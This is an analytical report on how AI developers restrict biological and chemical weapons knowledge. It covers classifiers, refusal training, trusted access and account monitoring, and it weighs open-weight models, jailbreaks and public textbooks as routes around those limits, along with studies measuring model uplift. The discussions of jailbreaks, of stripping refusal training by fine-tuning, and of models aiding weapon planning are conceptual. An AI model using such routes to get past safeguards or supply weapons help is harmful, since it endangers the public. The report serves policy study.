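# Open-weight models, jailbreaks and public textbooks as routes around AI knowledge restrictions

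## What do AI models withhold, and what counts as a way around it?

Companies that build large AI models keep them from giving some kinds of help, above all with biological and chemical weapons. The restrictions on Claude Fable 5, which the US company Anthropic released to the public on June 9, 2026, were unusually broad. For its first two months, the model answered almost no questions about biology. A separate program read each request, and when it detected biology or chemistry, it usually passed the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user saw a notice of the switch. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though on average they triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

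That average includes many people who never ask about biology, so it understates how often the block affects those who do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from two outside testers. Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to the older model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions, while Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Software work could also trigger the block. Patro (2026) reports in *Fable is not a useful model* that this happened when he asked for help translating a genomics program into another programming language.

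Anthropic had intended most of this. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while the company refined its safeguards. The update it announced on August 7 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, and Fable 5 began to answer everyday health questions and school-level biology questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5. The same is true for versions 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

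When Fable 5 does not answer a question, the person can usually still get help from Opus, within Opus's own restrictions, so they lose only the difference between what the two models can provide. Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. By June 2026 the company was no longer sure that this was enough, so it restricted Fable 5 more broadly. It was worried partly about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, and partly because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, which used unpublished results, models of Fable's class were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy.

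"Knowledge" here means facts and procedures that somebody has written down, as well as skilled work that the model does on request. A textbook can supply only the facts and procedures.

Much of the withheld material is dual-use knowledge, which serves both beneficial and harmful work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about those components might come from a pharmacologist or a poisoner, and its wording may not show which.

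### The layers of restriction

A model-level restriction is any measure in or around an AI model that keeps it from providing certain knowledge. Developers have five main kinds, which act at different points between the training data and the finished answer.

The earliest of the five is pretraining data filtering, in which a developer removes dangerous texts from the training data so that the model never learns what they contain. It is the only one that keeps the knowledge out of the model itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and that filters make mistakes, partly because the harmfulness of a text depends on its context. Kim (2026), in *The Open-Weight Problem*, points out that a filtered model can still use dangerous material that a user gives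 it. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that more than 100 scientists have called for action at an earlier stage, through tighter controls on sensitive biological data used in training.

Refusal training comes later, when the model has already learned whatever its data had to teach. The developer trains it further, with examples and human ratings of its answers, until it declines certain requests although it could answer them. The knowledge stays where it was. Kim calls this kind of safeguard "behavioral, not epistemic", which is a fair summary: the training changes what the model does with a request and leaves what it has learned in place. (Researchers have also tried to suppress knowledge in a finished model, a technique known as unlearning, but Bengio and colleagues report that current methods can fail under pressure and can disturb other abilities.)

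Fable 5's users ran into safety classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic writes rules for its biology classifier, prepares training data based on them, and trains the classifier on that data. Anthropic describes the outcome as a boundary on a range of content from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. The classifier blocks all harmful and dual-use content, plus a safety margin of requests that are very probably harmless. At launch the margin included nearly all of biology, and the August update shrank it. The checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a document can trigger a block even if the user's own words would not.

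A classifier can stop an answer from reaching the user, but it doesn't remove the knowledge from the model. Fable 5 is the clearest evidence for this, because Anthropic offers the same underlying model to approved organisations as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. Fable 5 has therefore learned the same biology as Mythos 5.

Account monitoring and bans restrict the user but don't remove knowledge from the model. Anthropic keeps all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, in part to catch attacks spread over many requests. It also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of leaked login details and new ways past its safeguards. It charges for many of the biology requests that its classifiers block, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. These measures may come too late to stop a first dangerous answer, but they limit how long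 a person can keep trying. Bengio and colleagues caution that some misuse is hard to spot in the records and that enforcement can penalize people who do useful safety research.

Trusted access loosens the other layers for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Anthropic vets these users by hand, checking their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with its policies and their information security. OpenAI also offers trusted access. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe themselves and their planned uses, and directs those who want its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to a separate application. Anthropic's scheme for its strongest models was slow to start. Its *Expanding support for scientists* says that the company, working with the US government, has enrolled the first participants, while other researchers in biology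 and chemistry remain limited to the Opus models. Because trusted access gives some people knowledge that is withheld from others, it depends on good vetting and on approved users keeping their accounts secure.

### Closed models, open-weight models and jailbreaks

Who runs the model determines how many of these layers stay in place. Users can reach a closed model, such as Fable 5, only through a service that its operator can monitor, change or withdraw. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek are examples.

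Three of the five layers (the classifiers, the account records and the vetting) are part of the operator's service, so they are absent when someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer. Refusal training is contained in the weights, but the user can undo it by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on chosen data). Kim notes that people have already published altered versions, so a user need not do this work personally. Only pretraining data filtering has a real chance of remaining effective after the download.

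Publishing a model's weights also can't be undone, because nobody can recall the copies that others have stored. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think puts a significant barrier in front of casual users. A closed model may not stay closed either. Thieves could steal its weights, although there was no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Competitors can also train a new model on a closed model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says it has found large-scale distillation attempts, and it gave Fable 5 a classifier against them because the resulting models might lack adequate safeguards.

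A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give what its restrictions are meant to withhold. A narrow jailbreak works for a few requests, and a universal jailbreak works across most dangerous ones. The difference matters because a person working on a long project has many questions and would need many narrow jailbreaks to get them answered. Anthropic concedes that it probably cannot prevent universal jailbreaks completely. Its stated goal is to make them so slow and costly that it can detect them and step in before anyone uses them at scale, so one successful jailbreak would not by itself mean the system had failed.

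### Compared with what?

Whether a restriction achieves anything depends on what people could do without the model. Researchers use the word uplift for how much better people do at a task with a model than with the sources they would otherwise use, which they call the baseline. In a hypothetical test, 20 of 100 people complete a task with web search alone, 35 with an open-weight model that is already public, and 40 with a new closed model. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over web search but 5 over the open-weight model. Both figures are correct, so a writer can make the new model look dangerous or harmless by choosing the baseline.

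Anthropic's wording is somewhat ambiguous about which other sources count. In June it defined uplift as help that a malicious person could not have received from other sources, and gave internet search engines as its example. In August it wrote that Fable 5 could provide capabilities that such a person "could not find anywhere else". That is a much stronger claim, since "anywhere else" includes every open-weight model. The company bases this claim on its own capability assessments.

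Marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond the baseline, applies the same comparison to society rather than to a single task. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a natural test for open-weight releases, but one that is complex to apply in practice. It depends not only on uplift on a task but also on how many people would misuse the model and whether succeeding at the task would bring them any closer to causing harm.

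### Three routes around a refusal

Substitution means turning to another source when the first is restricted, and it need not break any rule. Anthropic arranges a mild form of it whenever it routes a question from Fable 5 to Opus. A way around a restriction on dangerous knowledge is any source that supplies what the model withheld, in a form good enough for the task. A person refused by a closed model has three such routes: open-weight models, jailbreaks and public textbooks.

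| | Textbooks and papers | Jailbreak of a closed model | Open-weight model without working safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user needs | Access to the literature, and enough training to find, understand and combine it | An account, and a jailbreak that still works | A download, and a powerful enough computer (owned or rented) |
| What can go wrong for the user | Misreadings; steps that no author wrote down | A ban; partial or wrong answers | Weaker answers than the best closed models give; errors the user cannot recognise |
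| Who can observe the attempt | Hardly anyone, apart from libraries, websites and search engines | The operator, which sees every request | Nobody, if the model runs on the user's own machine; possibly a cloud provider |
| Whether anyone can close the route later | Hardly: copies are everywhere | Yes: the operator can change its safeguards for all users at once | No: new downloads may become harder to find, but existing copies keep working |

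Of the three routes, using the published literature leaves the fewest traces but requires the most skill. Part of laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down, and a reader working alone has no one to ask when a step fails. A successful jailbreak gives access to the strongest model available by any of these routes, but the company running the model monitors for jailbreaks. An open-weight model is somewhat less capable, but people can use it privately and keep it permanently.

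People can also combine the routes. Someone with an open-weight model that was not trained on a subject can give it the relevant papers, which is the weakness in data filtering that Kim describes. A test that measures each source separately may therefore underestimate what a determined person could do with two of them.

### Futile, or still useful?

One argument against these restrictions is that they are futile, because whatever a model withholds is available elsewhere or soon will be. The security writer Bruce Schneier comes close to this view in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026), an essay about the US government's action against Fable 5. He assumes that open models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones and concludes that any ban can at best delay the problem briefly. He thinks the delay might be useful if societies used it to agree on a response, but he doubts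 they will. The essay is mainly about hacking and a ban on a whole model, so its argument applies only partly to biology classifiers.

The opposite view is that the substitutes are worse, slower or riskier to use, and that a restriction works to the extent that this is true. It can succeed without stopping everyone, by leaving some people with a poorer tool, exposing others to detection and perhaps leading a few to give up. Anthropic's goal of making jailbreaks slow and costly fits this view. The company has an interest in believing that its safeguards work and that its model is better than anything people can download, which is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

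The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because they may be true of different people. A state weapons programme has trained staff and laboratories, and can run any open-weight model. A novice lacks the staff and equipment, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing dispute over whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or enables beginners, and the value of a restriction depends largely on the answer. A restriction may be more useful if beginners are the main danger, because they may be unable to make use of a clumsy substitute.

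The other crux is how long open-weight models take to catch up. Kim put their average lag at roughly three months in March 2026, while Bengio and colleagues estimated in February that it was less than a year. The Bengio estimate rests on an index of 39 general benchmarks, so it is only indirect evidence about biology, where the lag could be longer or shorter.

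## What can people learn from textbooks and published papers alone?

The argument that restrictions are futile is most tempting when any library holds the answers, as with the school-level biology questions that Fable 5 at first would not answer. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology took roughly this view in January 2024, concluding that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon because they provided no information beyond what was on the internet. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) agreed in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, and added that getting information is typically only an early step towards an attack. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the argument also rests on an older assumption about what a person can do with published text.

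### What the literature holds and what it leaves out

Biologists publish most of what they know about microbes because medicine and public health depend on it. Textbooks explain the principles, and handbooks describe standard laboratory methods in enough detail for a supervised student to follow. Historians have written case studies of past weapons programmes and how they failed.

A person with a particular goal still has to select the relevant parts from a huge number of papers, decide which of several conflicting accounts to believe, and arrange the steps in an order that perhaps no author has set out. Papers also give little help with troubleshooting, because they mostly report what worked. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, points to the many small decisions that scientists make at the bench and leave out of their methods sections. Textbooks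 also cannot teach manual skill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives the example of a theatre student who has to measure out exactly 50 microlitres of liquid without contaminating it.

In principle, someone could write down a selection, an order and a list of common failures, even if nobody has yet done so for a given purpose. It is much less clear whether anyone can write down tacit knowledge. This matters for language models because they mostly give their users words.

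### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, tested whether a few capable physicists could produce a credible bomb design from public sources. The test was called the Nth Country Experiment, and the "Nth country" was whichever small state might next try to build a stockpile.

Two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, began working half-time in May 1964, and Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965. All three had received their doctorates in 1964, and none had worked on weapons or trained in the branches of physics that weapons designers use most. According to Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), they could use any unclassified source they found. They could also ask the laboratory for calculations and experiments, but only in writing and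 only if they specified exactly what they wanted.

The staff who answered the physicists' questions were careful not to help by accident. In *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969) compare them to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether this road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is driving the other way. The physicists came to think that finding the right questions was a major part of their problem.

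They had a first complete design by December 1965 and submitted their final one a year later. The experiment ended in April 1967, after about three person-years of work, almost half of it spent on the final report and other documentation. The laboratory considered the experiment a success but classified most of the details of the outcome.

The result is strong evidence that trained people can do the selecting and ordering themselves. It also shows that this takes time, even for people who know the goal is achievable. The physicists kept underestimating how long they would need. At the end of 1965 they thought satisfactory calculations would take "a month or two", but the calculations took up much of the following year.

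However, making a weapon takes much more than a design on paper. The organisers excluded the problem of producing nuclear material and told the physicists to assume that a workshop could make any part in any shape. Nobody built the device. For the final, hypothetical "test", the laboratory's own experts worked out what would have happened. Two of those experts, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, reviewed the design using computer programs that the three physicists did not have. Their calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers, and they thought confidence in the predicted size of the explosion was unwarranted. The physicists wrote that judging how hard it would be for a real country to acquire nuclear weapons was outside the scope of their work.

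The three also had help beyond the library. When they wanted an experiment, specialists told them its likely result, whereas an outsider would have had to build the equipment and run it. But they could not discuss their ideas with experienced colleagues, which Frank considered a real handicap. It is hard to say whether the help or the handicap mattered more.

### Two attempts to restrict publication

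In 1979 the US government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the freelance writer who wrote it, said he had taken all his information from unclassified sources, as the Livermore physicists had in their secret work. The government argued that public information could become dangerous once somebody had put it together.

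The judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication in March. His ruling, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), rested partly on a finding that the article contained concepts he could not find in public sources. But he also gave weight to Morland's work on the parts that were public. He wrote that an author needed "sufficient expertise to recognize relevant, as opposed to irrelevant, information", and had to ask the right questions or guess well. Warren feared that the article might save a medium-sized country some time, as "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", though he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled scientists.

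The magazine then found that officials had mistakenly declassified two secret reports, which had been on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, for several years. It also pointed to newspaper and magazine articles that mentioned some of the same ideas. Warren refused to lift the ban in a second ruling in June 1979. He could not tell whether any foreign agent had read the reports. He also saw a marked difference between articles that mentioned many ideas, which might or might not matter, and one that set out the three that did.

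The ban failed anyway. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and listed published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that also disclosed the secret. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in November 1979. The lawsuit had probably made matters worse, because it gave experts a reason to identify the relevant sources publicly and showed readers which ideas the government considered important.

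During the case, the Federation of American Scientists warned that genetic engineering might one day raise the same problem. Genetic engineering did so in 2011, after two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, Wisconsin, produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. The groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December a US advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the methods or the specific mutations.

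Many flu researchers objected that health authorities needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Officials considered giving the full papers only to people with a legitimate need, much as AI companies now do with trusted access, but they could not set up a workable system in time. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March, after reading revised manuscripts, the US board changed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The journals published both papers by the end of June.

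Both disputes suggest that it is very hard to hold back a text once its authors want to publish it and other experts already know its contents. They are weaker evidence that holding it back would have been pointless. Nobody knows whether a weapons programme ever gained anything from Morland's article or the flu papers, so the benefit of a longer delay is unknown.

They are also imperfect precedents for AI, because a model-level restriction doesn't prevent anyone from publishing or reading. It stops the model from finding the relevant passages and putting them together, which is the part of Morland's contribution that Warren thought was easy to overlook. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies pandemic risks, told Transformer that there is a "stark qualitative difference" between getting a synthesised answer to a typed question and searching, probably without success, for the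 pieces.

### The tacit-knowledge thesis

Some scholars of biological weapons think that even a perfect synthesis of the published literature would be of limited use. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has made the best-known case for this view. She argues that written instructions capture only part of what their writers know, and that the missing part has been the main obstacle for past programmes. Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security policy, came to a similar conclusion after interviewing the scientists who built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. Their published method depended on a skill that their laboratory had developed over years.

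Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* gives the example of a Soviet anthrax weapon designed at a Russian institute. The institute sent extensive protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the factory still needed five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team of the original designers came to work beside them, and they then spent three more years adapting the process to local equipment, conditions and expertise. The final weapon differed from the original.

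She divides tacit knowledge into several kinds. Individuals have personal skills, some of which they may not be aware of. A team has communal knowledge that no single member fully possesses and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations have habits of work and reasoning that affect whether people learn from one another, and secrecy usually makes those habits worse. If she is right, a lone reader lacks much more than a few laboratory tips. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI makes a related point about individuals in *Tacit Knowledge*, emphasising the muscle memory and sense memory that people acquire from mentors.

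The usual example of a non-state group that failed because it lacked such knowledge is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had tried biological weapons first. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by then and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology.

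*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) is the source of much of what outsiders know about the cult's biological weapons programme. It draws on interviews with former insiders, some of them on death row. Bleek reviews its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. In 1990 the cult made an estimated 450 metric tons of liquid that it hoped contained botulinum toxin, and sprayed large volumes of it around Tokyo and elsewhere. There is no sign that anyone fell ill. One member slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning. The cult turned to anthrax in 1992 and released it the following year, with no known human casualties. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack.

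Comparing the cult's two programmes, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow the recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Bleek agrees that the case highlights the importance of tacit knowledge, and notes that the head of the bacteria programme had no such hands-on experience.

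But Aum is less clear-cut evidence for the thesis than its reputation suggests. Bleek thinks both failures most likely happened because the cult never had a harmful strain. Its anthrax was a vaccine strain, and it began mass production without evidence that the material could hurt anyone. That looks more like bad planning than a lack of manual skill. Bleek blames the cult's "often bungling approach" about as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be less inept. He also lists many other problems, and fixing any one of them would probably not have been enough, so we can't tell from this case how much tacit knowledge mattered by itself.

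### RAND's reply

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, a US research institute, argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they treat tacit knowledge as a dependable barrier. They define tacit knowledge so narrowly that anything somebody manages to explain stops being tacit. They then break technical projects into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and ask which of these a language model can describe.

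The RAND paper *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* uses Anders Breivik as its historical case. Breivik, a Norwegian far-right terrorist, built a bomb in 2011 with no formal scientific training, relying heavily on online sources. The paper treats his chemical work as more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. It also reports questioning three models from 2024 about producing live poliovirus, the virus that Vogel had studied, and judges their guidance accurate. One of the three, Llama 3.1 405B, is an open-weight model. An earlier version of the paper, from June 2025, adds that models may help skilled people as well as beginners.

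Breivik's success shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work without a mentor. But his work was in chemistry, where Danzig thought recipes were most useful, and Aum had also succeeded with a chemical weapon after failing with biological ones. One success is also little evidence of how many people try the same thing and fail unnoticed. The case is hard to use as an argument for restricting models, because Breivik had no language model. If his example carries over to biology, a persistent person may already be able to manage with the internet alone, which is what people who call the restrictions futile believe.

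The dialogues with the models are better evidence on the narrower question of whether a model can supply guidance that used to require an experienced colleague. A test of troubleshooting problems in practical virology, which SecureBio introduced in the spring of 2025, also suggests that it can. Transformer reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the expert virologists who took the test. Götting's explanation is that some knowledge may seem tacit only because people need years of experience to connect scattered pieces of information, while a model can hold them all at once. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* adds that this is worrying because long, specialised training used to limit how many people could acquire such skills.

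Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people without basic training cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that even faultless instructions do not give them laboratory skills or the ability to adapt a procedure to local conditions. She also objects to defining tacit knowledge as only tips that someone could put into words, because it is no surprise that a model can supply those.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence leaves room for doubt, though, because the factory at Stepnogorsk had to produce a weapon for a state, and a small group might be content with much less. It is also unclear what the visiting Russian scientists contributed. A model might do part of their job if they mainly answered questions and spotted mistakes, but it could do much less if they mainly demonstrated techniques by hand. She accepts that scientists who work side by side can make some of their tacit knowledge explicit,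 so the disagreement is partly about how much. Trials that put novices at a real laboratory bench, with either a model or web search alone, can test this more directly than the cases of Breivik and the Soviet programme.

### What "it is in the textbooks" proves

The claim that "it is in the textbooks" is usually true of individual facts, so a model that refuses to state a textbook fact does not keep it secret. The refusal mostly inconveniences students and researchers, who ask such questions far more often than anyone planning an attack. The Nth Country Experiment extends the point to some kinds of expert work. A government that can hire trained scientists and give them a few years can probably get much of what it needs from the open literature, and a chatbot's refusal is unlikely to stop it.

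A person who can find the textbooks may still need the model. Three physicists with doctorates needed years to turn public sources into a design, and they had a weapons laboratory to run their calculations. Someone who asks a model to choose the relevant papers, put the steps in order and explain why the last attempt failed is asking for help with this work that a library does not provide. Restricting such requests therefore withholds real help, even if every underlying fact is public.

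How much a model adds to published textbooks depends on the dispute over tacit knowledge. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, a novice with a very good model would still fail in the lab, so both the textbooks and the model are less dangerous than they look. If Brent and McKelvey are right, models can now supply much of what the textbooks leave out, and comparing the two by the facts they contain understates what a model adds. Neither view implies that publishing a piece of knowledge makes it harmless.

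## How much does a model add to textbooks and web search?

To measure what a model adds, researchers need to compare two similar groups of people doing the same task, only one of which may use the model. The studies that first raised alarm about open-weight models and biological weapons had no comparison group without the model, which led to a public dispute in 2023.

### The missing comparison

That year Anjali Gopal, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues ran a hackathon with two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Participants pretended to have openly malicious intentions and asked how to obtain a reconstructed pandemic flu virus. The ordinary version mostly refused, but a version with its safeguards removed by the researchers gave some participants nearly all the key information. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more advanced models would spread the knowledge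 needed to acquire such viruses.

Critics pointed out that nobody had tried the same task with a search engine. The researchers wrote that published sources held enough to map several routes to the virus, and that participants had lost considerable time to the model's invented facts and citations. When participants got stuck, the researchers questioned the model themselves to see whether it could produce the answer, which tests what a model can provide to someone who already knows what to ask. One of the researchers replied that the paper was mainly a warning about future models. He was quite uncertain whether Llama 2 was more useful than Google, and thought a controlled study could help settle it.

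In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn made a longer attack, checking the citations about biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argued that some highly capable models were too dangerous to release openly. The blogger said the evidence must at least show that a model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and that lacking this information is a real obstacle to making a weapon. In the blogger's view, none of the citations provided good evidence of either. The best were statements by Anthropic, whose experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning its models. Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with the internet alone, but it published no data. The blogger asked whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same things online.

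The critics were right that an experiment without a comparison group cannot show how much a model adds to textbooks and web search. But that also means the experiment is not evidence that the model adds nothing, and even the blogger counted Anthropic's statements as "more than zero evidence".

Two studies published in January 2024 tested how much a language model adds to internet access. In one, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND had 36 people plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with one of two models as well. Plans made with one model scored slightly worse than the internet-only plans and plans made with the other scored slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. The plans also had major flaws. However, the participants used the ordinary public versions of the models, and refusals hindered them. The study therefore measured what restricted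 models add, which is probably less than the same models could add without restrictions.

OpenAI avoided that problem by giving its participants a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and tested them on the steps of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. These differences were not statistically significant either. GPT-4 is now so old that neither study is much of a guide to current models.

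### Answering questions

The largest gains since then come from tests in which people answer difficult questions at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. The study recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered many written questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one long task each. People in the model condition could use several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and check them against each other. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

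Participants were right about 5% of the time without models and a little over 17% of the time with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large effect.

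Novices with models also outscored specialists on three of the four tests for which the study had specialists' results. On one of these, SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while specialists scored 22.2%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the specialists worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models alone usually did better than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, and novices with models scored 25.3%. Many novices evidently failed to ask the models for what they could do, or did not recognise correct answers.

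The advantage vanished on one of the study's eight sets of tasks, a long virology task. People without models scored slightly higher on it, 0.582 against 0.534, a difference small enough to be chance. For this task, the researchers had given every participant the published paper that describes the relevant method. They suspect this removed much of what a model could have contributed, because participants had to read a paper rather than search for literature.

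If the researchers are right, their result supports both sides of the argument about textbooks. A person who already has the right paper may do about as well without a model, but someone has to identify that paper first, and in this case the researchers did. The result also suggests that a safeguard that blocks detailed instructions but lets the model name the best source may withhold less than it seems to.

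The explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody did the same task without the paper. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, and the models sometimes refused. The models did not receive the paper and had to find literature themselves. Most people in this part of the study did only one task, so the groups were small.

In the study's most quoted finding, Zhang and colleagues write in their summary that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining dual-use information despite safeguards. Later they write that 89.6% of the people with models gave no indication of difficulty, which is a weaker claim because people may not mention a refusal that they got around. The participants were also answering test questions, which look less suspicious than a request for help with an attack, and some had experience in testing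 models for weaknesses. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under a stricter safety designation than its earlier models. The figure is decent evidence that the safeguards of mid-2025 seldom interrupted this kind of work, but their conclusion that safeguards hardly mitigate dangerous use in realistic situations seems too strong.

The researchers acknowledge several other weaknesses. Participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions posted online. The researchers also could not rule out that people in the internet-only condition secretly used a model, though hourly pay without bonuses gave most of them little reason to. None of these weaknesses seems likely to explain a gap as large as 5% to 17%.

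Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of technology, tested models without human users. For a pilot benchmark published in July 2026, it sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. A program ran equivalent web searches to gather what a competent person could find in a comparable time, and the organisation graded how much the model's answer added to this baseline.

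In about a third of the responses, the model gave real help with building a weapon or preparing to kill many people that a normal web search would not have supplied. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models exceeded the web-search baseline at least once, and nine gave accurate material that someone could act on. Each model answered about 90 requests, so exceeding the baseline once is a low threshold. If the automated search was a fair substitute for a person, the finding contradicts the US biotechnology commission's 2024 view that models provide no information beyond what is on the internet. However, a patient reader with access to a university library might well find more than the automated search did.

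The models' compliance depended heavily on the reason the user gave. They complied 17% of the time when a request stated a wish to cause harm, and 42% of the time when the same technical request came from a supposed researcher. Across the pilot, 57% of responses were full refusals, and in another 15% the model warned about the danger and then supplied the content. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations.

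Whether a model was open or closed mattered less than one might expect. The safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, with the Chinese company MiniMax's model close behind. Other people had removed the safeguards from two of the open-weight models in the sample, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

Tech Against Terrorism regards all its figures as lower bounds because each test was a single question with no follow-up and no jailbreak. That is reasonable for how readily the models answer, but less obviously right for how dangerous the answers are, since nobody tried to use them. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation has listed.

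### Planning

Writing a plan is harder than answering a question because the parts of a plan have to work together. Several planning trials by Anthropic suggest that models have become more useful since 2024 but have not yet produced a plan that experts would expect to work. In early 2025, Anthropic found that beginners planned somewhat better with a model, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

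In April 2026, Anthropic reported a more demanding trial with a version of Claude Mythos Preview without refusal training. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders marked each protocol on a 96-point scale and checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people with the model earned about 64% of the points, and the six with only the internet earned about 37%. But the protocols written with the model had 4.3 critical failures on average. The best had two, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

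A large improvement in score can still leave the chance of success close to zero. As a rough calculation, suppose that the 18 possible failures are equally likely and independent. A person who averages 4.3 failures then avoids each one about 76% of the time and avoids all 18 less than 1% of the time. If the average fell to 1.8, the level that Anthropic had set in advance as notable, the chance of a flawless protocol would be about 15%. Real mistakes are not independent, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they suggest that moderate further progress in models could raise the chance of success much more than past progress has.

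The groups were small, and a difference of one failure may mean little. People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures. An earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, but could spread its 16 hours over an extra day. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. Anthropic cautions that even a perfect protocol would be difficult to carry out.

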